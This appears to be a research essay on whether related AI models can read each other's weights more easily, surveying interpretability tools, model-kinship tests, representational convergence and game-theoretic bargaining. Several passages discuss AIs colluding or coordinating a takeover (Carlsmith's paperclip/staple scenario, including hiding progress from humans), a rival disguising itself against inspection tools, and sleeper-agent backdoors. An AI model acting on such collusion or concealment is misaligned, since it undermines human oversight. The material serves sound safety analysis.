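# Whether shared architecture and training make one AI's weights easier for another to read

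## What it means to read a model's weights, and what two models can share

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Engineers fix the network's layout, called the architecture, and a training process then adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network has learned by looking inside it. This is hard because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

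Most of this research is designed for a human reader. The reader could instead be another AI that holds a rival's weights, because the rival's developer published them or someone stole them. Sharing an architecture, training data or a common ancestor with the rival might help it read them, but hardly anyone has tested this with actual rivals. Researchers have measured how similar different models are internally and how well tools made for one model work on another, so any conclusion about rival AIs is an inference from those measurements.

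### What there is to read

Most of the models at issue are transformer language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Their weights stay fixed from one text to the next. The open model Llama 3.1-8B uses the same set of about eight billion weights whether it is writing a poem or adding two numbers. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. When the model processes "The capital of France is", each layer produces a new list of a few thousand activations at the word "France".

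Interpretability tools for transformers often look at the residual stream, a running vector (an ordered list of numbers) that each layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here Attn is the attention block, which moves information between tokens. MLP is the block that transforms information at each token, and h′_ℓ is the stream after attention has added its output. Because each block adds to the stream, a late layer can use what an early layer wrote. For example, if layer 5 marks the subject as plural, layer 20 can use that to favor "are" over "is".

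A network's features are the properties of its input or computation that it represents. Researchers usually model each feature as a direction in activation space. An activation vector h is then roughly a sum of these directions, h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is the direction for feature i and αᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. A well-studied example is a chat model's tendency to refuse a request. The linear approximation fits some known features badly.

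A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of unlabelled candidate features and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. A person or a language model then names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One might be named "mentions of bridges", for example.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that uses a model's activations to detect a property the researcher chose in advance. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for sleeper agents, which are models with a harmful behaviour that only a trigger sets off. To build it, MacDiarmid and colleagues took the average difference between a model's activations on two sets of prompts, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. The single direction given by this difference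 separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking.

A researcher can add a direction to the activations instead of just measuring it. A direction used this way is called a steering vector. If v is the refusal direction, steering changes the activation h to h + αv. A positive α pushes the model towards refusing, and a negative α pushes it towards complying.

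The last tool is the verbalizer, a language model trained to describe in words what another model's activations contain. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built verbalizers that take activations and an ordinary question as input. Some of the models they tested these on had been fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) to play the game Taboo, hinting at a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The researchers ran such a model on a prompt that did not contain the word, copied its activations, and asked the verbalizer what the word was. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) covers a variant closer to an SAE, in which an English description replaces the dictionary. One network puts the activation into words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from those words.

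### Running the model, or reading the numbers alone

SAEs, probes, steering vectors and verbalizers work on activations, which exist only while a model runs. But anyone who has the weights, along with the architecture, the tokenizer and enough hardware, can run the model on any input and record or change any activation during the run. A customer using the same model through a company's chat window can't record or change its activations. So it makes sense to count tools for activations as ways of reading weights, even though they don't examine the weights directly.

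A narrower kind of reading looks only at the weights. Running a model shows only what it does on the input it gets, so the activations may never reveal a backdoor triggered only by a phrase the reader doesn't know. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to take in the raw weights of other networks and answer questions about them. It detected a common type of backdoor with an AUROC of 0.93 and a wider mix of attacks with an AUROC of 0.81, although its training had included no backdoored models. However, the networks it read were toy transformers with about 2,000 parameters. In a preliminary test, the language model had to reproduce the computation of a single MLP block in one pass. Its accuracy stalled at 45%, which it could reach while ignoring that block's weights. It reached 99% on whole toy models only when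 ordinary code handled the steps between the matrix multiplications.

General-purpose models without such training have a harder time. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the full weights of small image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers each, and no way to run them. The model was good at local arithmetic. It worked out that one network had stopped after about three training steps, and it found the pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, a well-known set of test images. But when Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to other output positions, Claude found the new grouping but was wrong about every class pair it interpreted, apparently because it was reciting the usual CIFAR-10 order from memory. It also mistook a highly accurate satellite-image classifier for one trained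 on animal photos. These are mostly single runs with one model, so they don't establish a limit on what an AI could do.

Ahmed also recounts a more optimistic report by Takehi and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra used a small network's weights to name the game the network had learned to play. But Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic. It could do so only after it was allowed to inspect their attention patterns, which requires running the models. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) makes the same distinction by giving frontier models a calculator, to separate having a network's weights from being able to compute with them.

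Some methods combine analyzing the weights with running the model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a 67-million-parameter language model into a sum of very simple matrices, looking for a split in which only a few pieces matter on any given input. They are explaining the weights, but to find out which pieces matter, they have to run the model with pieces removed. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) gives the general reason: a matrix can be split in many ways, and the weights alone do not show which parts the model uses on its data. An AI trying to understand a large rival model would almost certainly run it.

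### Degrees of kinship

Pythia and OLMo are two families of open language models that researchers often use for comparisons, because they include versions that differ in one ingredient at a time. With examples from them, the relations between two models run from closest to most distant like this:

| Relation | Starting weights | Architecture | Training data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | Same | Same | Same | Two downloads of one file |
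| Descendants | Same trained base model | Same | Shared up to the base, then different | Llama 2 and Llemma, a fine-tune of it |
| Same start, different data order | Same random numbers | Same | Same, reshuffled | Pythia-160M runs with different data seeds |
| Siblings | Different random numbers | Same | Same | Pythia-160M runs with every seed different |
| Same architecture, different data | Different random numbers | Same | Different | OLMo models trained on different text collections |
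| Unrelated models | Different random numbers | Different | Different, and usually the tokenizer too | A Pythia model and an OLMo model |

The descendants of a base model are the base itself and all the models fine-tuned from it. Their shared origin can remain detectable after extensive further training. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) devised a test for common origin. The hidden units inside a layer have no natural order, so unit 12 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 12 in a model from a separate run. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether matched units are in the same positions. Among 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 architecture, tests of this family identified all 69 related pairs. They still worked on Llemma, whose further training came to more than a third of Llama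 2's original training budget. A reader with both sets of weights can therefore usually tell whether the other model is a descendant of its own base.

Two runs that start from the same random weights end up much less close than descendants, which share a finished base. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network for a while, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two towards different solutions. The researchers checked this by mixing the two final sets of weights in varying proportions, and the mixtures performed worse than either network. Networks that had already been through pretraining (the long first phase of training on general data) were orders of magnitude more stable, although more pretraining made some language models less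 stable.

The standard sibling models come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which includes ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size share an architecture and training text, and differ only in the random seeds that set their starting weights and the make-up of their training batches. Accuracy was mostly consistent across runs, but the runs agreed only moderately on individual questions from two science tests, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

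The order in the table is a convenience, because two models can share some of these ingredients without sharing others. Some OLMo pairs share their starting weights but not their training text. Llama 3.2-3B has a different shape from Llama 3.1-8B, but its developers cut its initial weights out of the larger model, as Zhu and colleagues confirmed layer by layer.

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, does not fit into the order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses both common forms. With hard labels, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. With soft labels, it learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Either way, distillation transfers behaviour but no weights, and the student may be a copy of the teacher's base model or a model from another family.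 Zhu and colleagues therefore count a distilled student as independent of its teacher if the two began from different random weights. That is sensible for tracing where a model's weights came from, but it leaves open whether a student that has learned to act like its teacher also comes to resemble it internally.

### What would count as easier

"Easier to read" can mean at least three things, and a related model might have an advantage in only one of them.

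The most obvious measure is accuracy, or how often the reading is right. On the Taboo models, the verbalizer of Karvonen and colleagues named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. Such scores need a baseline, because a verbalizer is a language model and can guess a plausible answer. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that standard verbalizer benchmarks can be solved without access to the target's internals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives an example of a subtler problem. A verbalizer may describe an internal state as the model's belief that it is being tested, when the state only reflects that the prompt looks artificial. Experiments that compare test prompts with ordinary ones can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

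Training a verbalizer also takes data and compute. Karvonen and colleagues trained each of theirs on about a million examples, which took 10 hours of processor time on an H100 chip for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion. Those are small amounts for an AI developer. A reader might also avoid repeating the full training for every new target. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one shared verbalizer for several model families and trains only a small adapter for each.

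Finally, a tool built on one model may work on another unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues trained their verbalizers on a base chat model and applied them to its fine-tuned variants with no further training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same kind of reuse on lightly fine-tuned models, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest. Even within a single training run, though, a probe or SAE fitted at one checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of the model) gets worse when applied to another, according to Barez and colleagues.

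If a tool for reading weights fails on a new model but works again after a little refitting, a reader that shares the model's architecture and training saves some compute and little else. Sharing them would matter far more if it let the reader find things in the weights that an unrelated model couldn't find with any amount of compute.

### Three views

On the first view, shared architecture and training make one AI's weights easier for another to read, perhaps much easier. The homogeneity argument is that two such AIs should represent things in similar ways, so what one knows about itself, or has built to study itself, should apply to the other. The privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model trained to explain its own internals does so better than another model trained to explain them, gives this argument some support. But that hypothesis is about a model explaining itself, and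 extending it to similar models requires a further assumption.

The second view is that capable models converge whether or not they are related. It builds on universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and algorithms. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which models share algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong form, in which their representations also converge. They find more support for the weak form. If the strong form holds, a model can read an unrelated model's weights about as easily as a related model's.

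According to the third view, even models with the same architecture and data differ inside, because chance early in training leads them to learn different features and algorithms. A sibling would then be nearly as hard to read as an unrelated model, and only descendants, which share trained weights, would be easy to read. Whether this view is right depends largely on whether siblings have different internal structure or the same structure in rotated coordinates.

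## The view that similar AIs can read each other more easily

The claim grew out of a debate about how similar advanced AIs will be. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that developers will probably build and train most powerful AIs in nearly the same way, a scenario he called a homogeneous takeoff. He concluded that such AIs would cooperate easily, because they would have similar structures and might share almost all of their weights. Bargaining failures, in which two sides miss a deal that would have helped both, would then be unlikely.

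When a critic objected that humans are structurally similar too and still fail to coordinate, Hubinger answered mainly that AIs with human-friendly goals and AIs without them would not exist at the same time, so the most dangerous kind of bargaining would not come up. He did not say that similar AIs would read each other's weights. That idea comes from a reply by Jesse Clifton, who has worked on AI conflict at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Clifton asked how similar architectures or weights would help agents with different goals, and suggested that they might make it easier for the agents to verify things about one another. This was one of a few possibilities he listed, and he was unsure how much similarity would reduce the risk of failure.

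Spelled out, the suggestion is an argument in four steps:

1. Rival AIs will often be related, through a shared architecture, shared data or a shared base model.
2. Related AIs have similar internal structure.
3. Similar internal structure makes a rival's weights cheaper to read.
4. Cheaper reading helps AIs reach agreements, because each can check what the other wants and whether it will keep its word.

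### Will rival AIs be related?

Hubinger's reasons for expecting similar AIs are mostly economic. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so its owner will deploy many copies and fine-tune them for new jobs. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license that model than to train their own. A government that distrusts foreign AI may insist on training its own, but a failed training run would be so expensive that the safest course is to copy a method that has already worked.

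Another participant in the debate compared AIs to fighter aircraft. Almost all the fighters of the First World War were biplanes, and those of the Second were metal monoplanes that differed only in details. One exception to this pattern is the Manhattan Project, which developed two quite different atomic bombs at once because nobody knew which design would work, and both did.

The most similar AIs are agents that run on the same model. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) say in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that this is already common, partly because users all choose from the few most capable models. For example, two companies might use the same model to negotiate a contract with each other. Reading weights would be pointless in that case, because the agents have identical weights and differ only in the instructions that each company put in the prompt. An agent would need to see its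 counterpart's prompt to learn the lowest price the counterpart will accept.

Open models have many descendants because anyone can fine-tune published weights. Zhu and colleagues found many related pairs among Llama 2 models, but they chose those models to try out their test, so their results don't show how common descendants are among rivals.

Distillation can link models even when different laboratories train them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. If so, those models have learned partly from Claude's outputs. They aren't descendants of Claude, though, because they received none of its weights.

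Kundu and colleagues cite studies that found models from different companies also behave alike in their creative work, errors, vulnerability to adversarial attacks and choices in strategic games. However, two models can give the same answer for different internal reasons. Laboratories also publish too little about their architectures and data for outsiders to judge how closely their best models are related. Many AI agents are clearly related to the agents they deal with, but it is much less clear that the leading laboratories' separate models are related to each other.

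### Will related AIs have similar internals?

The case is strongest for models related by descent, such as Llama 2 and Llemma, whose hidden units still match. Hubinger also expects fine-tuning to change little that matters in a very capable model. He thinks that once a model can do every task its owner needs, fine-tuning mostly directs it to the right one.

His critics thought he was conflating several kinds of similarity. One expected AIs to share learning algorithms but not fine-tuning data. Another expected the trained models to differ, because somebody will repeat an expensive training run from scratch if it works, and because fine-tuning can turn a model into more or less a different one.

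This objection weakens the part of Hubinger's economic case about copying recipes more than the part about copying models. An organisation that fine-tunes a licensed model gets a descendant of it, while one that copies the recipe gets a sibling at best, and usually something more distant, because its data will differ. Kwok and colleagues found that even runs with the same starting weights can diverge early in training, so copying a recipe gives much less reason to expect similar internals than copying a model does.

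Even AIs descended from the same model may come to differ in important ways. Clifton pointed out that developers may tune nearly identical AIs separately, each to represent its own principal (the person or organisation it acts for). This could change how an AI models its counterparts and what it considers fair, though he had little intuition about how large the changes would be.

The size of the changes may matter less to a reader than what they affect. Suppose two firms fine-tune the same base model to negotiate. One trains its model to keep promises, and the other trains its model to break them when that helps it get a better deal. The models might still be alike in grammar, arithmetic and knowledge of contract law. But each firm wants to know whether the other's model keeps promises, and its own model's internals are a poor guide to that. How much of a model's goals lies in the part it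 shares with related models is a separate empirical question.

A shared base does offer one way round this problem. If the reader has the base model's weights, it can subtract them from the rival's:

ΔW = W_rival − W_base

The result, ΔW, is everything the rival's further training changed. A reader can then focus on those changes and how they affect the model's behaviour. It can't do this with a sibling, because there is no common trained model to subtract.

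### Does similarity make reading cheaper?

An AI with access to its own weights can experiment on itself as much as its computing budget allows. It might find a direction in its activations that is present when it plans to break a promise, then look for the same direction in another model descended from its base model. It would have to start the search again with an unrelated model. Karvonen and colleagues' verbalizers worked on fine-tuned variants of the model they were built for, which is some evidence that tools carry over between related models. The AI would have a further advantage if the privileged access hypothesis holds for the internals of related models as well as for its own.

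A shared base model might also help by reducing how much the reader has to take in. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, point out that if two AIs take each other's weights as input, at least one must take in a network as large as itself or larger. Most successful models are far larger than their inputs, and the team knew of no general-purpose networks that had learned to act on each other's full weights. A reader with the same base could start with ΔW, the other AI's changes from that base, which is sometimes much simpler than the full weights.

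But an AI can be similar to a rival without understanding it. An AI does not know its own weights just because it runs on them, much as people don't know how their own neurons are connected. It has to study itself first, and an unrelated AI could study the same base model if it had a copy and enough computing power. In that case the advantage comes from the research, and being related only makes it more likely that someone has already done it.

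Familiarity can also mislead, as it apparently did when Claude misread Ahmed's rearranged image classifier. An AI reading a similar AI's weights could likewise assume that a feature means the same thing as in its own network. That assumption would be most likely to fail in the parts that the other AI's developer had deliberately changed.

If the rival expects an inspection, it could also exploit the similarity by guessing which tools a similar AI will use and trying them on itself until it finds a disguise that works. This is speculative, but it rests on the same reasoning as the claim that similarity helps the reader.

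AIs may not be able to read each other's weights in this way at all. In a report on AIs that feign good behaviour to gain power, Carlsmith discusses a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI that wants to make paperclips inspects the code of one that wants to make staples, and finds a commitment to share the gains if the staple-maker takes over. Carlsmith writes that, for neural networks, the staple-maker would have to edit its own weights to contain the commitment. Interpretability would also have to be good enough for the paperclip-maker to verify it, and the AIs would probably have to hide that progress from humans. Carlsmith considers the first two requirements quite strong for AIs that are only somewhat more capable than people. If no available method can confirm a commitment in any large network, similarity between the AIs won't help.

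### What reading would do for bargaining

Clifton named two obstacles to agreement that verification might reduce. One is private information, such as the highest price a buyer would pay. The other is the inability to commit, when both sides would gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to carry it out.

Reading another AI's weights can prevent private information from blocking a deal. In an invented example, an AI is selling something that cost its owner 40 to another AI whose developer has trained a spending limit into its weights. The seller thinks there is a 70% chance that the limit is 100 and a 30% chance that it is 50. Asking 50 guarantees a sale and a profit of 10. Asking 100 gives an expected profit of 0.7 × 60 = 42, so the seller asks 100. In the other 30% of cases the deal fails, although any price between 40 and 50 would have suited both sides. If the seller could read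 the limit from the buyer's weights, it would ask just under 50 in those cases and the deal would go through.

Reading the buyer makes this trade more efficient, but nearly all of the gain goes to the seller. The split changes if the buyer can also read the seller, because it then learns that the seller would accept anything above 40 and is bluffing when it threatens to walk away from an offer of 45. If both AIs have each other's weights and similar resources, their similarity helps them equally. A one-sided advantage comes from unequal access, for example when one developer has stolen the other's weights and kept its own secure.

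Game theorists have shown what transparency can do most clearly in the case of commitment. Their standard example is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. If each player is a program that can read the other's code, the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect" makes cooperation stable, because anyone who submits a different program loses the other's cooperation. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the theory to cover private information, which they note earlier work on transparent agents had neglected.

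Credibility helps with threats as well as promises. Clifton himself says that AIs may be more willing to commit to carrying out coercive threats if they can verify each other's commitments. In another comment, he describes a war that starts even though neither side's AI is badly misaligned. Leaders hand military decisions to AIs that they wrongly believe to be highly competent, and the AIs make hair-trigger commitments. Once something sets these off, the AIs keep fighting, partly because each remains unsure of the other's resolve. If the AIs could read each other better, they would be less uncertain, but hair-trigger commitments might also become more tempting because the opponent could see that they were real.

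The theory also doesn't guarantee that transparent AIs will reach a good outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues note that full transparency usually creates many equilibria, which are outcomes where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Some of these are much worse for one or all of the players than the equilibria of the game without transparency.

An AI that receives a rival's weights by agreement also needs to know that the rival actually runs them. The rival could hand over a doctored copy, or keep other copies elsewhere that behave differently. A shared ancestor helps only a little, because the test by Zhu and colleagues could confirm that the weights descend from a known base, but not that the rival is using them. A trusted third party that hosts the rival could confirm that it is, and could do so equally well for unrelated AIs.

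### Cooperation without reading

Similar AIs might also cooperate for reasons that don't involve reading each other. Clifton suggested that they would tend to have similar expectations and notions of fairness, which would make it easier to agree on terms. They might also be more likely to adopt the same safeguards, such as surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is a harmless stand-in that an AI adopts so that threats will target that goal instead of something its principal values. Clifton raised the possibility that surrogate goals reduce bargaining failure only if every party uses them.

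AIs that want the same things may not need to bargain. Carlsmith expects an AI's values to be closer by default to those of its successor, or of a model another laboratory trained in a similar way, than to a typical human's. But he adds that AI motivations may depend heavily on the details of training, so they might diverge more than human values do.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that similarity can support cooperation even between AIs with opposed interests that know almost nothing about each other. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player submits a rule with a single number, its threshold θ, and cooperates if its measured difference from the other player is no greater than θ. The measured difference is

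d = |θ₁ − θ₂| + Z

where Z is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate and get 3 each. Suppose Player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that it can defect more often. The thresholds now differ by 0.1, so Player 1 defects 20% of the time, which raises its average payoff by 0.2. But Player 2 also sees a larger difference and defects 10% of the time, which lowers Player 1's average payoff by 0.3. Player 1 ends up with 2.9 instead of 3, so it does better to stay similar.

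Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, this one number can support every cooperative outcome that full transparency can. They also trained small neural networks to play a more complex version of the game. Networks trained only against each other generally ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained the networks to do well against both exact copies and random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation.

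Neither player in these games has to read the other's weights. A mediator could supply the measure of difference, or the players might see that their developers used the same code. So cooperation between two related AIs is not evidence that either can read the other.

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models respond to similarity in this way. They gave nine models a score for how similar they were to their opponent and had them play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, sampling each decision ten times. Without a score, the eight newer models almost always defected. Six of the nine never cooperated at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with the full switch occurring between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores.

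The source of the similarity score seemed to have little effect on the models. They responded similarly whichever benchmark the researchers used to calculate it, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. When models instead judged similarity by reading another model's written reasoning, they consistently rated it very similar to their own. Kundu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln, in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected its opponent to reason the same way, rather than on whether the two were the same model.

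## The view that capable models converge, so kinship adds little

The argument from similarity assumes that an AI would have to start its search over when it moved from a relative's weights to an unrelated model's. If all capable models ended up with much the same internals, an AI could study itself, or any open model, and use what it learned on every rival.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

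The best-known form of this idea comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in architecture, training objective and type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that good enough networks recover the same world behind both. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the idea more strongly, saying that any method of learning representations will arrive at the same one, up to some transform.

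Two networks may have activation vectors of different lengths with no axes in common, so nobody can compare the numbers directly. Huh and colleagues compared the similarities between inputs instead. If f(x) is the vector a model computes for input x, the model's similarity score for two inputs is the inner product

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

For each input, they listed the k other inputs most similar to it in each of two models, then took the fraction that the two lists shared. They averaged this fraction over all inputs to get an alignment score between 0 and 1. Two models score highly if inputs such as a photo of a beach tend to have the same closest neighbours in both, even if the models represent those inputs with different numbers.

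Huh and colleagues applied this measure to 78 vision models. Those that did well on many visual tasks were closely aligned with one another, while the weaker ones varied more. They then compared vision models given Wikipedia images with language models given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it aligned with the vision models. But the score only reached 0.16, meaning the two kinds of model shared about one in six of their nearest neighbours. The researchers leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

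The trend towards convergence also depends on the measure. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, note that the trend is very weak in CKA, another common similarity score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the trend on technical grounds.

### Why training might lead models to the same place

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. One is that every task a model must perform rules out some representations. Many representations are good enough for telling cats from dogs, but far fewer are good enough for a thousand tasks at once. Predicting text from the whole internet involves a huge range of tasks, so few representations should be good enough for it.

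Capacity is another reason to expect convergence. If a best representation exists, two large models are more likely to reach it than two small ones, even if their architectures differ. The small models may both be unable to express it and fall short in different ways.

The last reason is that training favours simple solutions. A very large model could fit its data in many complicated ways, but neural networks tend to find simple fits even when developers don't explicitly penalise complexity. Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias gets stronger as models grow.

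The capacity argument depends on the other two. If several representations are equally good, making a model larger doesn't determine which one it learns, so the range of tasks or the preference for simplicity has to narrow the options to one.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. A network learns by distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, its similarity scores approach

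K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

plus a constant. This is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, or how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If images and sentences both record every event without losing any information, these probabilities are the same for both. A network trained on images and one trained on text will then end up with the same similarities.

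Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to them. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that longer, more detailed captions raised the alignment between language and vision models. Missing information is less of a problem for two rival AIs that were both trained on most of the public internet. It could still matter if one was also trained on private data, such as its developer's internal code.

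### Matching features between language models

High alignment means two models group the same inputs together, but to read a rival, an AI would also need to find particular features inside it. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAE features in one language model have counterparts in another.

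They ran both models on the same text and paired each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activity was most correlated with it. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. They then used two measures that ignore rotation to test whether the paired features were arranged the same way in each model. SVCCA finds the combinations of directions in the two sets that line up best, and RSA compares the distances between features within each set.

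A middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, two open Google models, had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, and an RSA score of 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The two models' features therefore line up well as a group, but the distances between them agree much less. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Semantic Convergence* and got SVCCA scores of up to 0.73, with random pairs below 0.04. In both studies, the middle layers matched best.

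Beating random pairing shows only that the match is not an accident. The filters also removed most of the features, typically leaving about 20% of the pairs, so the scores describe only features that have a good partner. The method compares activations token by token, which requires a shared tokenizer. Lan and colleagues therefore compared models only within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families, so their results provide little evidence about unrelated models.

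Their appendix also compares more closely related models. Between Gemma-1-2B and its fine-tuned version, about half of the pairs passed the filters and the SVCCA score was 0.84, which suggests that descent still matters. But in a similar comparison with Gemma-2-9B, only 22% passed on average. The SAEs themselves add noise. Two SAEs trained on the same small Pythia model from different random seeds scored only 0.376 on average at matching layers, although these were less thoroughly trained than the SAEs in the main experiments.

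All of these matches are correlational. Lan and colleagues did not change a feature in one model and check that changing the matching feature had the same effect in the other. A probe or steering vector from the smaller Gemma model would not fit the larger one without some kind of translation, because the residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger. Son and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that researchers could build tools on the smaller model and use them unchanged on the larger one.

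### Changing the architecture

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared a transformer, Pythia-160M, with Mamba-130M. Mamba has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running state that it updates at each token. Both models were trained on the same text collection and use the same tokenizer.

Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of both models and ran them on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they recorded the highest correlation with any feature in any layer of Mamba. They also measured how well Pythia's features matched those of a second Pythia training run, and those of a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model. They repeated all this with models of 2.8 billion parameters. The average correlations were:

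| Pythia's features matched with | Small models | 2.8B models |
|---|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same model | 0.806 | 0.878 |
| Another Pythia training run | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |

For the small models, a random baseline almost never averaged above 0.2.

This is some of the best evidence that a shared architecture adds little. Among the small models, moving from the same model to a sibling lowered the correlation by 0.081, and changing the architecture as well lowered it by only another 0.044. In the larger models, changing the architecture lowered the correlation slightly more (by 0.055), but the matches were better overall. However, the result may partly reflect the choice of Mamba, because Pythia's features had an average correlation of only 0.61 with those of RWKV, a hybrid of a transformer and an older recurrent design.

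The experiment also held the training text fixed, so it can't rule out that data matters. The best matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word or punctuation mark. More abstract features, which an AI looking for a rival's intentions would probably care about most, usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues think that two such features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. They saw the same pattern between the two Pythia runs, so the architecture isn't the main cause.

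Wang and colleagues also causally compared the mechanism that lets language models continue a repeated pattern. After "Harry Potter" has appeared once, a second "Harry" makes "Potter" more likely. In transformers, one attention head records at "Potter" which word came before it, and a second head looks that record up when "Harry" appears again. To find the equivalent in Mamba, they replaced selected activations with ones from a run on altered text and watched how the prediction changed. Replacing the running state at layer 17 had by far the largest effect.

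Wang and colleagues concluded that Mamba uses the same algorithm as transformers, with a difference they call "off by one". Mamba combines "Harry" and "Potter" at the token after "Potter", while a transformer combines them at "Potter" itself. An AI that knew only transformers would know what to look for in Mamba but would at first look at the wrong token. This finding supports the weak form of universality, but it covers only one very simple mechanism, and they judged the similarity by eye instead of measuring it.

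### One dictionary for several models

Instead of matching features after the fact, researchers can train one SAE on several models at once. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three vision models with different training objectives. ViT learned to classify labelled images, SigLIP to match images with text, and DinoV2 to recognise different views of the same image. At each step, the researchers picked a model i at random, encoded its activations A⁽ⁱ⁾ into a shared list of 6,144 features, and used that list to rebuild the activations of all three. The training minimised the total error,

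L = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Ψ⁽ⁱ⁾(A⁽ⁱ⁾) D⁽ʲ⁾‖

where Ψ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the encoder for model i and D⁽ʲ⁾ holds the directions that model j uses for the shared features.

The list from one model predicted the activations of the others better than guessing their average. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models. For roughly the 100 most important, activity in one model coincided with activity in both others at least half the time. Some features were active only in DinoV2, including ones for converging perspective lines and tilted scenes, which suggests that its training objective affected which features it learned.

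The joint training rewards shared features, so finding them is partly a result of the method. Comparing them with features from SAEs trained separately on each model is more informative. Between 23% and 38% of the shared features had a close match in those SAEs, while random directions had none. Thasarathan and colleagues think the rest are concepts that ordinary SAEs miss, but some could come from the joint training. They did not test whether the shared features have the same causal effect in each model.

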